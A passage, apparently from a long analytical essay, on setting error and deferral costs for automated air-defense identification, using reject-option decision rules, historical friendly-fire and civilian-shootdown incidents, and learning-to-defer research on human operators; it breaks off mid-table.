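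The paper has no separate category for civilians and counts neutral aircraft as friends, which makes C_C equal to C_F by assumption. This also distorts the evidence, because an airliner never answers a military query, while friendly aircraft in the example stay silent 40% of the time. When hostile aircraft are compared with airliners, silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 1 = 0.9, which slightly favors "airliner". The strongest combination then has a ratio of 108 instead of 270, even if the other three sources are as reliable for airliners as for friends.

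The cost table also leaves out time. "Assume enemy" has the same cost for an aircraft that is still far away as for a missile about to hit, though the operator has much longer to investigate the aircraft.

Ralston expected sensor performance to be the hardest input to obtain, because it varies with range, altitude and viewing angle, and no test program could cover every case. A panel of experts could supply estimates in the meantime. Intelligence staff would supply the prior odds, and the costs would depend heavily on commanders' judgment. The costs in the paper's example are arbitrary, and Ralston left the effect of changing them to later research.

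Mindrup's (2005) Air Force Institute of Technology thesis, *An Investigation of the Effects of Correlation and Autocorrelation in Classifier Fusion*, extended the method by giving "no declaration" its own cost. A subject matter expert set the costs at 10 for declaring a friend hostile, 5 for declaring a hostile contact friendly and 1 for making no declaration. With these costs, Chow's rule declares a contact hostile when the posterior probability that it is hostile is at least 0.90, declares it friendly when that probability is at most 0.20, and makes no declaration in between. The threshold for declaring a contact hostile is the same as in Ralston's example, although neither set of costs comes from data on actual losses.

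Mindrup also found that the rule chosen on cost alone sometimes declared a contact hostile when none of the classifiers had reported "hostile". He converts all such declarations into abstentions and calls this step a "political correctness" heuristic. Ralston's sources could produce the same result. If an aircraft does not answer the query and the other three sources can't identify it, the combined ratio is 7.4. Once there are five hostile aircraft for every four friendly ones, the threshold is 7.2, so the lowest-cost label is "hostile". An airliner would often produce the same results from all four sources, so the heuristic has more merit than its name suggests.

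### Capping errors instead

Ralston also describes a rule that uses no costs. Suppose a commander requires that the system declare less than 1% of friendly contacts hostile and less than 1% of hostile contacts friendly. The system starts at the top of the ranking and declares "hostile" on each combination until the next one would break the first limit. It then works up from the bottom, declaring "friend" until the next combination would break the second. It makes no declaration on the combinations in between.

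With the four sources, the limits allow "hostile" on the top seven combinations and "friend" on the bottom twelve. The results differ sharply from those of the cost table at 9 to 1:

| Outcome | Cost table | 1% caps |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly contacts declared hostile | 0.06% | 0.98% |
| Hostile contacts declared hostile | 12.8% | 49.0% |
| Friendly contacts declared friendly | 88.3% | 62.3% |
| Hostile contacts declared friendly | 8.7% | 0.96% |
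| Friendly contacts left unknown | 11.7% | 36.7% |
| Hostile contacts left unknown | 78.5% | 50.0% |

The caps leave 38% of all contacts without a declaration at 9 to 1, about twice as many as the cost table does. Ralston regards this as the trade-off for holding errors down with mediocre sensors.

The paper introduces the cap as a limit on the chance that a declaration is wrong, but its formula limits the share of friendly aircraft that the system declares hostile. These rates can differ widely. If friendly aircraft outnumber hostile ones 9 to 1, the system would make 49 correct and about 9 wrong "hostile" declarations per 1,000 contacts, so 15% of them would be wrong. At 99 to 1, it would make about 5 correct and 10 wrong, so two-thirds would be wrong. The system would still be within its 1% cap, although under the cost table, it would never declare a contact hostile at that ratio.

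#### Optimizing within the caps

Laine (2005), in *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option*, and Laine and Bauer (2008), in *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion*, turned caps into a general method for designing recognition systems. The decision maker sets limits on errors and abstentions. The method then searches the possible thresholds and ways of combining sensors for the design that correctly declares the most targets within those limits. The measure of success also accounts for the time a system needs, which Ralston's costs do not.

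Turnbaugh (2009), in *A Hybrid Template-Based Composite Classification System*, describes a later version of the method that sets separate maximums for critical errors, which confuse hostile with friendly, and non-critical errors, which confuse one type of target with another on the same side. It also sets minimums for the share of targets correctly declared and the share of contacts on which the system makes any declaration. According to Turnbaugh, Laine's original version makes no declaration when a contact's score falls inside a window, and the search chooses the window's center and width. Turnbaugh's system instead abstains when the scores of the two best matches are too close, relative to the full range of scores for that contact.

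Laine and Bauer tried the method on radar data from ten ground targets. They compared two ways of combining two radar channels, a simple logical rule and a neural network. Laine found that performance depended on the prior probabilities, the permitted share of abstentions and the acceptable error rates. Instead of costs, a decision maker who uses the method has to supply several other numbers that affect the result.

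Turnbaugh counts friends declared hostile and hostile contacts declared friendly together as critical errors, so a single limit on these errors can contain an unstated judgment about their relative costs. A 2% limit on 1,000 declared contacts would allow 20 errors, in any mix of the two kinds. With the invented costs of C_F = 100 and C_M = 20, 20 fratricides would cost 2,000 and 20 missed threats would cost 400, but either would use up the whole allowance.

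### Limits on abstentions and on average cost

The cost of deferring may be harder to state than the costs of errors, because it can be in different units, such as minutes of an operator's time rather than aircraft lost. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* analyzes two rules that don't require this cost. A bounded-improvement rule caps the average cost of a system's declarations and has the system declare on as many cases as possible within that cap. A bounded-abstention rule sets a minimum share of cases on which the system must declare and minimizes the average cost of those declarations.

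Franc, Prusa and Voracek prove in the paper that both of the other rules lead to the same kind of decision as Chow's rule. The system still compares the lowest expected cost of any declaration with a threshold, though it may have to choose at random in cases exactly at the threshold to use up its allowance. The threshold is d in Chow's rule and follows from the limit in the other two, so setting the limit amounts to setting d indirectly. Under all three rules, the system needs the costs of errors to calculate the expected cost of a declaration.

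With Ralston's four sources, the invented error costs, a deferral cost of d = 10 and prior odds of 9 to 1, Chow's rule defers on 5.7% of contacts. A designer who allowed deferrals on 5.7% of contacts, without setting d, would get the same rule. If the odds move to 99 to 1, hostile contacts become rare and most doubtful cases carry a smaller expected loss. A system that keeps the 5.7% allowance then uses the spare part on contacts it could have let pass at little risk, deferring even where holding fire has an expected loss of only 0.6. The allowance now implies that deferring costs about 0.6 instead of 10, although the operators work no faster and make no fewer mistakes than before.

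The proof covers only a single limit on average cost or on abstentions. Separate caps for each kind of error, such as Ralston's two limits of 1%, need their own calculation.

### The cost ratio that a cap implies

Take the simplest case, in which the system must declare every contact either hostile or friendly. The single threshold for declaring "hostile" is then at posterior odds of C_F/C_M, so anyone who knows the likelihood ratio at the threshold can work backward to the costs:

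implied C_F/C_M = likelihood-ratio threshold ÷ prior odds

The National Academies' *Assessment of the Scientific Information for the Radiation Exposure Screening and Education* (2005) gives an equivalent relation for choosing the cutoff in a medical screening test.

Ralston's 1% cap on friends declared hostile provides a threshold to try this on. The last of the seven combinations it allows has a ratio of exactly 20. It arises when an aircraft gives a valid friendly reply but the other three sources all report "hostile". Counting how many such aircraft there would be among 100,000 contacts shows what the cap permits as the mix changes:

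| Friendly to hostile aircraft | Friends with this combination | Hostiles with this combination | Implied C_F/C_M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 7.5 | 150 | 20 |
| 9 to 1 | 13.5 | 30 | 2.2 |
| 99 to 1 | 14.9 | 3 | 0.2 |

At even odds, declaring these aircraft hostile makes sense for someone who rates a fratricide as up to 20 times as bad as a missed threat. At 99 friends to 1 hostile, it makes sense only for someone who rates a missed threat as at least five times as bad as a fratricide, because about five friends would come under fire for each hostile aircraft engaged. The implied cost ratio falls a hundredfold even though nobody has changed how they value an aircraft or its crew. These figures are slightly loose, because the next combination has a ratio of 15 and any threshold between 15 and 20 gives the same rule, but the prior odds have a much larger effect.

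Allowing the system to abstain doesn't remove the implied costs. At 9 to 1, Ralston's twin caps make the system declare "hostile" on contacts that are 69% likely to be hostile, but withhold "friend" from some that have only a 0.8% chance of being hostile. If each declaration leads to the matching action, then under Chow's two limits the first figure implies a C_F of about three times d, and the second a C_M of about 130 times d. A pair of 1% caps implies roughly equal costs at even odds, but at 9 to 1 it implies that a missed threat is at least 40 times worse than shooting down a friend.

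The same translation works for the windows in Laine's version of the method, provided that the scores are calibrated probabilities:

implied C_F/C_M = lower edge ÷ (1 − upper edge)

A window from 0.50 to 0.90 implies that a fratricide is five times as bad as a missed threat. Any window centered on 0.50 implies that the two are equally bad, however wide it is. Finding the best window under a set of caps therefore also gives a set of costs for which Chow's rule would make the same decisions.

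A defender of caps could reply that people who use them don't intend to set an exchange rate between fratricides and missed threats. The commander may be promising friendly pilots that their risk of being falsely declared "hostile" will stay below 1% on each encounter, however many enemies are in the sky. That aim is coherent, and some people prefer a cap for moral reasons. But keeping the promise still means missing some threats, and the commander has accepted those misses whether or not anyone calculated them. The expected number of misses changes with the prior odds.

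### What caps are good for

A cap on the share of friends that a system declares hostile is easy to test because that share does not depend on how many enemies there are, which is also why the implied costs drift. A test range can measure the share with friendly aircraft alone, without an estimate of the mix in a future war. If the system makes no mistakes in 299 independent passes by friendly aircraft, the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. A buyer can write such a limit into a requirement and test whether the manufacturer has met it. If the requirement were instead to "minimize expected cost", the two sides would be left arguing about the costs and the prior odds.

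Low error rates are harder to verify. The cost-table method falsely declared 0.06% of friends "hostile", and confirming a rate that low would take about 5,000 passes without a mistake. Even then, the result would apply only to the ranges, altitudes and viewing angles tested.

Caps can also show that the sensors aren't good enough. A cost table always produces a rule, even if the rule is to defer on everything, but a set of limits may be impossible to meet. Albrecht (2005), in *Combat Identification with Sequential Observations, Rejection Option, and Out-of-Library Targets*, found cases in which only 1% of threshold settings satisfied all the limits for one classifier, against 25% for another. This would show a buyer that the first classifier had little room for error.

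A designer can keep a cap in the requirement and still calculate the cost ratio it implies for each mix of aircraft the system may meet. If the commander considers a fratricide five times as bad as a missed threat and the system has to choose between "hostile" and "friend", the likelihood ratio required to declare an aircraft hostile should be 5 when friends and hostiles are equally common, 45 when friends outnumber hostiles 9 to 1, and 495 at 99 to 1. Only four combinations of reports from Ralston's four sources reach 45. Declaring "hostile" on those four would misidentify 0.2% of friends, so a 1% cap is already too loose at 9 to 1. No combination reaches 495, so the cap that matches the commander's judgment at 99 to 1 is zero.

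## What goes into the cost of each error

In the examples so far, a fratricide has been five times as bad as a missed threat, with no reason given. Replacing these invented costs with defensible ones requires listing the consequences of each kind of error and deciding which to count. Past incidents are a good guide to what the consequences are but a less reliable guide to their size, because there have been few incidents and luck greatly affected how many people died.

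Each cost also has to be an average. A defender who fires on a friendly aircraft may miss, and the crew of an aircraft that is hit may eject in time. Suppose half of these shots miss, a hit costs 190, and a miss costs 10 for the inquiry and the damage to the crew's confidence. C_F is then the average of the two, 100, which is the invented figure used throughout.

### Fratricide

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornet that was about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. It then fired at a second Super Hornet and narrowly missed. The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025. The fullest accounts drawn from it are TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Seck's minute-by-minute reconstruction, *Five minutes of chaos*.

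The cruiser Gettysburg directed air defense for the carrier's group of ships but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with them. It had rejoined three days earlier and had no part in planning the carrier's air strikes that evening on Houthi forces in Yemen. Link 16, the data link that shares positions between ships and aircraft, was down for three hours from about 6 p.m. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected, and commanders switched some of the returning strike aircraft to defending the ships. The change surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called superiors to object.

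The group faced a real threat and shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones around that time, according to an official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. But nearly every means of telling those weapons from the group's own aircraft failed. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having radar trouble. The transponder system had worked only intermittently for weeks, sometimes displaying old replies, displaying no Mode 5 replies at all, or failing to match replies to tracks. The sailors on watch did not know this. They also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and they had labelled the two jets "unknown".

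In the earlier battery example, silence was ten times as likely from a hostile contact as from a friendly one. When the ship's own equipment can't receive or display a reply, friendly and hostile contacts both appear silent, so the likelihood ratio drops to 1 and silence doesn't help distinguish them. The Gettysburg's crew thought the system worked, so they had no reason to make that correction.

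The cruiser's crew mistook the first Super Hornet, a tanker on its landing approach, for an anti-ship cruise missile. The jet's two crew members watched the interceptor leave the ship and assumed it was meant for a drone. When it turned toward them, they ejected moments before it hit. The second jet's crew had just seen that explosion when another missile headed toward them. The pilot lit the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it.

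Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. The strike group's military lawyer had noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile. Seck reports that the officer running the watch still did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

Investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted by Task & Purpose, but also found that people at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy had relieved Hodges in January 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasizes human failings more than equipment, citing too little joint training, sailors who failed to challenge a mistake forcefully, and poor cohesion across the group.

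#### Adding up the damage

Nobody died in this case, so it can't be used to estimate the largest component of C_F, the loss of life. Other cases can, including the 1991 deaths and those of the three airmen whom Patriot batteries killed in 2003. The material loss here was a Super Hornet, which the Navy never recovered. The aircraft costs about $60 million, according to Navy Times' *Navy releases ‘catastrophic’ findings involving USS Harry S. Truman*.

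A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system, and TWZ also reports 15 new training initiatives. The repair bill is better treated as the price of better sensors than as part of C_F, where adding it to the price of the jet would give $115 million. The transponder fault affected ships across the fleet and existed before anyone fired, so repairing it was worth the money whether or not it had already led to the loss of an aircraft. Any extra cost of doing the work in a hurry belongs in C_F.

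Some of the harm can't be measured in money. Investigators found that the aircrew's accounts reached social media because the crews were upset that nobody seemed to be correcting the problem or holding anyone responsible. A pilot who distrusts the ships below may fly differently near them, and some of the crews who switched off their transponders over Vietnam had reasoned similarly.

#### When an ally fires

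Trust between allies is harder to observe, because governments that need each other have reasons to hide any loss of it. On 2 March 2026, early in the war between the United States and Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, thanked Kuwait for its support in the same statement that announced the loss, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). At least one of the pilots was shot down again a month later, this time by Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *F-15 pilot shot down over Iran was downed in Kuwait month prior* (2026).

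The cause is still uncertain. Sources told the Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit three jets. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relayed the report but could not confirm it. In June, Iranian pilots said on state television that their own raid into Kuwait had caused the confusion (Binnie, *Iran conflict 2026*, 2026), but they had an obvious interest in saying so. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still cited only the March statement, which suggests that investigators had published no findings by then.

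Even estimates of the three aircraft's value differ. JNS, a news agency, put it at about $120 million in January 2026 dollars, and New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) put it at nearly $250 million. This is partly because the cost of a lost aircraft depends on how its owner replaces it. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for all equipment lost in the war up to August, cited by the Congressional Research Service, ranges from $1.9 billion to $3.3 billion depending on how the Pentagon replaces it.

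The most recent case is an American F-16 that went down near Oman on 4 December 2026, after Iranian drone and missile attacks on shipping. CENTCOM's preliminary finding is that the cause was "incorrect targeting", the Pentagon's new term for friendly fire, by another American aircraft. An unnamed official told Toropin (2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*) that American forces had fired on the jet, but two days later it was still unclear whether they had hit it (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The pilot survived. The full investigation continues, so the case adds a lost aircraft to the record but not yet a reliable explanation.

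#### Return fire and stricter rules

A force targeted by mistake may shoot back. In Iraq in March 2003, the pilot of an American F-16 received a warning that a radar had locked on to the aircraft. The pilot fired a missile at the source, which was an American Patriot battery, and damaged its radar. Nobody was hurt, but the battery could no longer defend anything. A mistaken shot at an ally or a neutral country could start a larger exchange of fire, and C_F would have to include that risk.

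A fratricide also changes how commanders set their rules afterwards. Suppose that after a shootdown a commander triples C_F from 100 to 300 and leaves d at 10. With Ralston's four sources and nine friendly aircraft for every hostile one, the likelihood ratio needed for a "hostile" declaration rises from 81 to 261. The system then declares 2.7% of hostile contacts hostile instead of 12.8%. The stricter rule sends about a tenth of all hostile contacts to the operator in order to spare 0.05% of friendly ones. (Doubling C_F to 200 would have changed nothing, because no combination of reports falls between the two thresholds.)

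Whether C_F should include those extra misses and delays depends on why the commander tightened the rule. After the Gettysburg incident, there was a good reason to demand more evidence, since the transponder system was unreliable. Tightening the rule for that reason corrects the probabilities, and the resulting delays would have been worth accepting even if the cruiser had missed both jets. C_F should include only the misses and delays that result from tightening the rule more than the evidence justifies because the last accident is fresh in people's minds, since only those are a consequence of the fratricide itself.

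### Civilian misidentification

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board, 66 of them children. The Airbus A300 had taken off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The cruiser's crew were in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time and mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter.

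The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis system had recorded the flight correctly. The aircraft was climbing, and its transponder was sending a civilian code. But a crew member reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14s, possibly picked up from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and others told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was descending toward the ship. Fogarty thought stress and unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a major role. The investigation concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information available. A separate inquiry by the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, found that the airliner had no equipment to receive the military distress frequency on which the ship sent most of its warnings.

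Deaths dominate any estimate of C_C, and their number varies enormously because "civilian" covers both a light aircraft with one person in it and a full Airbus. By headcount alone, which is only one way to compare them, shooting down flight 655 was 145 times as bad as killing the crew of a two-seat fighter. If C_F = 100 is the cost of those two deaths, C_C for such an airliner is 14,500. At d = 10, the system would have to defer whenever the chance that a contact was a full airliner exceeded about 0.07%, and no test program is likely to show that a system's probabilities are accurate at that level. A designer might do better to give large airliners their own category than to include them in an average C_C.

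In 1996, eight years after the shootdown, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for everyone else. It called the payment voluntary and admitted no liability. The total is close to the current price of one Super Hornet. It was the amount the two governments could agree on in a settlement that also ended Iran's case before the International Court of Justice, and it should not be taken as the full cost of the error.

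The diplomatic damage lasted longer than the lawsuit. On the day of the shootdown, American officials said that the aircraft had been outside its air corridor and descending, but the Navy's investigation contradicted both claims. The United States later acknowledged that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters when it fired. Many Iranians never accepted that the attack was a mistake. In January 2020, when President Trump threatened to strike 52 sites in Iran, President Hassan Rouhani told him to also remember the number 290, the number of people killed in the shootdown. Two days later, an Iranian air defense unit expecting an American attack shot down a Ukrainian airliner outside Tehran, killing 176 people.

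C_C can still be set, but it is risky to base it on the damage visible in the first few months. The money was the smallest part of the damage and the easiest to count.

### Missed threats

On 28 January 2024, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia hit Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding dozens of other people. Two unnamed officials said the next day that nobody had tried to shoot it down, possibly because the defenders mistook it for an American drone returning to the base at the same time. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) reported this account as preliminary. Some later press reports suggested instead that the drone flew too low for the base to detect it.

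If the defenders saw the drone and took it for their own, a system with a higher C_M might have sent it to an operator instead of letting it pass. If nothing detected the drone, there was no contact to classify, and no value of C_M would have helped. Tower 22 therefore shows how much harm a missed threat can do, but it is weak evidence that better costs or thresholds would have prevented this miss.

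Missed threats have after-effects too. American aircraft struck militia targets in Iraq and Syria within a week of the attack. In 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The Stark had tracked the aircraft but not fired. Afterwards, the American rules of engagement for the Gulf emphasized more strongly a captain's duty to act before an attacker could shoot. The captain of the Vincennes was operating under those rules a year later. Fratricide pushes commanders toward holding fire and a missed threat pushes them toward shooting, so each error can make the other more likely.

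The recent American cases do not obviously support a C_F five times as large as C_M. The Gettysburg, Kuwait and Oman incidents destroyed five aircraft but killed nobody. The Tower 22 attack killed three people. According to a report that TWZ relayed, a drone also got through to a base in Kuwait and killed six Americans during the same attack in which the F-15Es went down. Five incidents are far too few to estimate an average from, and ejection seats saved the crews in the first three. Still, a commander who defends the ratio of five must be counting costs other than the deaths in these cases, or expecting future fratricides to kill more people.

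#### Payload, target and later defenses

C_M varies from contact to contact more than C_F does, because a hostile drone may be heading for an empty stretch of desert or for a barracks. Three quantities determine how much a defender loses by not firing:

C_M = harm if the threat arrives × chance that this shot would have stopped it × chance that later defenses fail

The formula includes the chance of a hit because C_M compares holding fire with engaging, and an interceptor that misses prevents no harm. The table applies the formula to four invented cases, all with d = 10.

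| Invented case | Harm if it arrives | Chance this shot stops it | Chance later defenses fail | C_M | Hold fire up to p = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile aimed at a ship with close-in defenses | 250 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.50 |
| The same missile, close-in defenses broken | 250 | 0.8 | 1 | 200 | 0.05 |
| A missile with a much larger warhead, close-in defenses working | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 80 | 0.125 |
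| A small drone aimed at a storage yard with no other defenses | 25 | 0.8 | 1 | 20 | 0.50 |

The missile in the first row could do ten times as much harm as the drone in the last, yet both have the same C_M because something else will probably stop the missile. If the close-in defenses break, the limit for holding fire falls from 0.50 to 0.05. Without the option of deferring, the threshold for firing would fall from 0.83 to 0.33, and the system would shoot at contacts that were twice as likely to be friendly as hostile. If a recognition system keeps C_M fixed while its ship's other weapons run out of ammunition, that C_M will end up far too low.

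Missile defense planners have long accepted different risks of a missed threat depending on what they are defending. *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense*, by Weiner and Rocklin, summarizes work begun in 1976 at Lincoln Laboratory, a research center that MIT runs for the Defense Department. In its analysis, a city's defenders need a very low leak probability, the chance that a hostile missile gets through, and they often use two or more layers of defense to reach it. A higher leak probability is acceptable for missile silos, but their defense has to be cheap.

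C_M depends heavily on what the defense protects, even when the warhead and the sensor are the same. A single nuclear warhead hitting a city is a catastrophe. A force of silos exists to be able to retaliate, and it still can if some of them are destroyed, so losing one silo among hundreds does little harm.

Weiner and Rocklin note that two independent layers, each letting through 10% of the warheads, together let through only 1%. The 0.1 in the first row of the table depends on that independence. A missile that the first sensor misidentified may be hard to recognize, and a second layer looking for the same features will be more likely to miss it too. If the close-in defenses stop only half of the missiles that the first layer wrongly lets pass, C_M in the first row is 100 instead of 20. Data links can make this worse, because a "friend" label that one unit attaches by mistake and sends to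 every other unit disables all the later layers at once.

### The interceptor that is no longer there

A false engagement also uses up an interceptor. Weiner and Rocklin treat this as the main cost of firing at the wrong object, because the wrong objects in their problem are decoys, and destroying a decoy does no harm in itself. An attacker mixes decoys with real warheads so that the defender wastes interceptors on them and runs out.

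One measure of a sensor's ability to tell warheads from decoys is the distance between their average readings, in standard deviations. Suppose an attack consists of one warhead and ten decoys, and interceptors never miss. With a separation of zero, the sensor is useless, and a defender who wants a 90% chance of hitting the warhead has to fire at 90% of all the objects, which takes almost ten interceptors. With a separation of three, the defender fires at only about 4% of the decoys and uses 1.3 interceptors on average, so better identification reduces the number of interceptors needed. In another example, the attacker has room for ten warheads and can replace each one with ten decoys. Against a defender with only eight interceptors, the most damaging attack contains no decoys, because ten real warheads are enough to exhaust the defense.

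To bring this into the cost table, write s for what an interceptor is worth if the defender keeps it. Suppose a battery has a 25% chance of running out before the attack ends, and that one more interceptor would then have dealt with a threat whose C_M is 20. That makes s = 0.25 × 20 = 5. Firing costs s whether the contact turns out to be hostile or not, so the expected loss from engaging becomes (1 − p) × C_F + s. If the system can't defer, it should fire when:

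p ≥ (C_F + s) ÷ (C_F + C_M)

With the invented costs, including s raises the threshold only modestly, from 100/120 (0.83) to 105/120 (0.875), because C_F is so much larger than s. Against decoys, the only cost of a false engagement is the interceptor, so s raises the threshold from zero to s/C_M, and the defender should fire whenever the object is more than 25% likely to be real. As interceptors run short, s rises toward 20. At 20, the defender should not fire even at an object that is certain to be a threat, because the defender expects to need the interceptor for one at least as bad.

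Warships generally have to return to port to reload their launch cells, so a ship's s can rise steeply during a single long attack. The Gettysburg fired two interceptors at its own side's jets while real drones were reportedly still in the air. Using up those interceptors was a minor cost compared with the loss of a Super Hornet, but it would not have been minor for a ship with only two left.

### When costs don't add

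Chow's rule judges each contact separately, which is right only if two fratricides are twice as bad as one. But a second fratricide can do more harm than the first. An ally may accept an apology after one accident but ground its aircraft after another. The same applies to losses of scarce equipment. The Congressional Research Service asks whether losing aging aircraft that exist only in small numbers, such as the E-3 radar plane, could leave gaps in other parts of the world. A small fleet may still be able to cover every task after one loss but not after the next.

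Costs can also rise more slowly. If the first missile sinks a ship, a second one that hits the wreck adds little. For silos, the cost barely rises with the early losses, rises steeply as losses bring the force below what it needs to retaliate, and rises more slowly after that.

An invented example shows when this changes a decision. Two contacts approach together, each 92% likely to be hostile and 8% likely to be friendly, and d is 10 for each. A first fratricide costs 100 and a second adds 200. Applying Chow's rule to each contact separately gives an expected loss of 8 from engaging, which is less than d, so the decision is to fire at both.

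If the two contacts' identities are independent, firing at both is still right. The second shot has an expected loss of 8.64, only slightly more than 8, because the chance that both are friendly is small. But if the contacts are either both hostile or both friendly, the second shot kills a friend only if the first one did too, and its expected loss is 0.08 × 200 = 16. The system should then fire at one and defer on the other, although the evidence about them is identical.

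Pairs like this are common because the errors behind fratricide tend to share causes. One broken transponder display made two Super Hornets look hostile within a minute of each other, and the cruiser had targeted a third. In Kuwait, three jets from the same air force went down in one engagement. A designer who can't calculate costs for whole groups of contacts can at least raise C_F after each shot whose result is still unknown, or require more evidence for the second of two contacts that arrive together.

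The outcome of the first shot is also evidence about the next contact. If an operator learns that the first of the pair was friendly, the probability that the second is hostile falls from 0.92 to zero, and no choice of costs would justify firing. That information is useful only if someone receives it and acts on it before the second missile hits.

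## Why the cost of deferral rises sharply in air and missile defense

Most examples so far set the deferral cost d to a single value, usually 10. In practice, d depends on who answers the system's question and how long the answer takes. Its two parts are the harm done by the delay and the expected loss from the operator's errors. Machine-learning researchers have studied the second part since 2017, usually for cases that can wait, such as medical images. With an incoming missile, the harm from delay can rise within about eleven seconds from zero to twice the expected loss from firing.

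### The operator's own errors

Chow's rule sends the operator the contacts that the system classifies with the least certainty, which helps only if the operator can identify them more reliably than the system can. Suppose the system would have an expected loss of 8 on each of two contacts if it decided alone. An operator with a camera can identify the first quite reliably, with an expected loss of 2. The second is a fighter seen head-on that could be an Su-27 or an F-14. The camera helps little, and the operator's expected loss is 9. A system that uses one average d for both contacts will defer both or neither, although only the first is worth deferring.

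Learning to defer is the branch of machine learning that deals with this problem. Madras and colleagues introduced it in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). They trained a model to decide a case or pass it to a later decision maker, taking into account that decision maker's strengths and weaknesses. For any given share of cases passed on, the model and decision maker together were more accurate than when the model considered only its own uncertainty. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed how to train such a system using only samples of the expert's decisions. In air defense, those samples would be records of how operators had identified contacts whose true identity later became known.

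*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) and *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) build the cost of deferring from two terms, a fee and a cost for the expert's mistakes, as Yu and colleagues do for the cost of a review. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) uses the same two terms but lets the set of available experts change from one case to the next. In all three papers, the fee doesn't depend on how long the expert takes.

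The contact in the earlier example is 92% likely to be hostile, 3% friendly and 5% civilian. If C_C and C_F are both 100 and an operator is wrong about 8% of contacts of each kind (an invented rate), the expected cost of the operator's errors is 0.08 × (0.92 × 20 + 0.08 × 100), or about 2.

The 8% error rate will not stay constant through a long watch. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier methods for assuming that human accuracy is constant. Its system counts the cases it has already sent to a person and models that person's accuracy as rising during a short warm-up and then falling. In one simulated curve, accuracy starts at 90%, climbs to 100% and ends at 70%. These curves come from general research on mental fatigue, and nobody has fitted them to missile crews. But if an operator's accuracy did fall to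 70%, the errors would add 7.9 to the cost of deferring on the example contact, nearly as much as the expected loss of 8 from firing without asking.

The operator's accuracy can also depend on which contacts the system defers. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) argues that when one kind of case is much more common than another, deferral skews the mix of cases that reaches the human, which can trigger human biases. An operator who has confirmed twenty hostile contacts in a row may be more likely to confirm the next. An error rate measured on ordinary traffic could therefore understate the operator's errors on deferred contacts.

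### The engagement timeline

The harm from delay depends on geometry. In an example with invented numbers, a missile battery detects a contact 36 km away, flying straight toward it at 300 m/s. The battery's interceptors average 900 m/s and can't hit anything closer than 3 km. The crew needs 10 seconds to launch after an order. If the shot misses, the crew needs 5 seconds to notice and fire again. Each shot has a 0.7 chance of a kill, and the battery will fire at most two interceptors at one missile.

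The decision deadline comes from working backward:

- The missile reaches the minimum range of 3 km after 33,000 ÷ 300 = 110 seconds.
- An interceptor needs 3.3 seconds to fly 3 km, so the last useful launch is at 106.7 seconds.
- The order for that launch has to come 10 seconds earlier, at 96.7 seconds.

Getting two shots takes an earlier order. The second launch can be no later than 106.7 seconds, so the first interceptor must have met the missile and missed by 101.7 seconds. The missile is then 5.5 km away, which is 6.1 seconds of flight for the interceptor. The first launch therefore has to be at 95.6 seconds and the order at 85.6. (If the battery were willing to spend a third interceptor, an order within 70.7 seconds would allow it.)

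With two shots, the leak probability is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. With one it is 0.30, and with none it is 1. Even a prompt order leaves a leak probability of 0.09, so deferral should be charged only for the increase:

delay charge = probability of hostile × C_M × (leak probability − 0.09)

C_M is still 20, but here it stands for the harm when a hostile missile gets past the battery. The earlier formula for C_M also included the chance of a hit, which the leak probability now supplies. For the contact that is 92% likely to be hostile, the costs are:

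| Order arrives | Shots | Leak probability | Delay charge | Operator's errors | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
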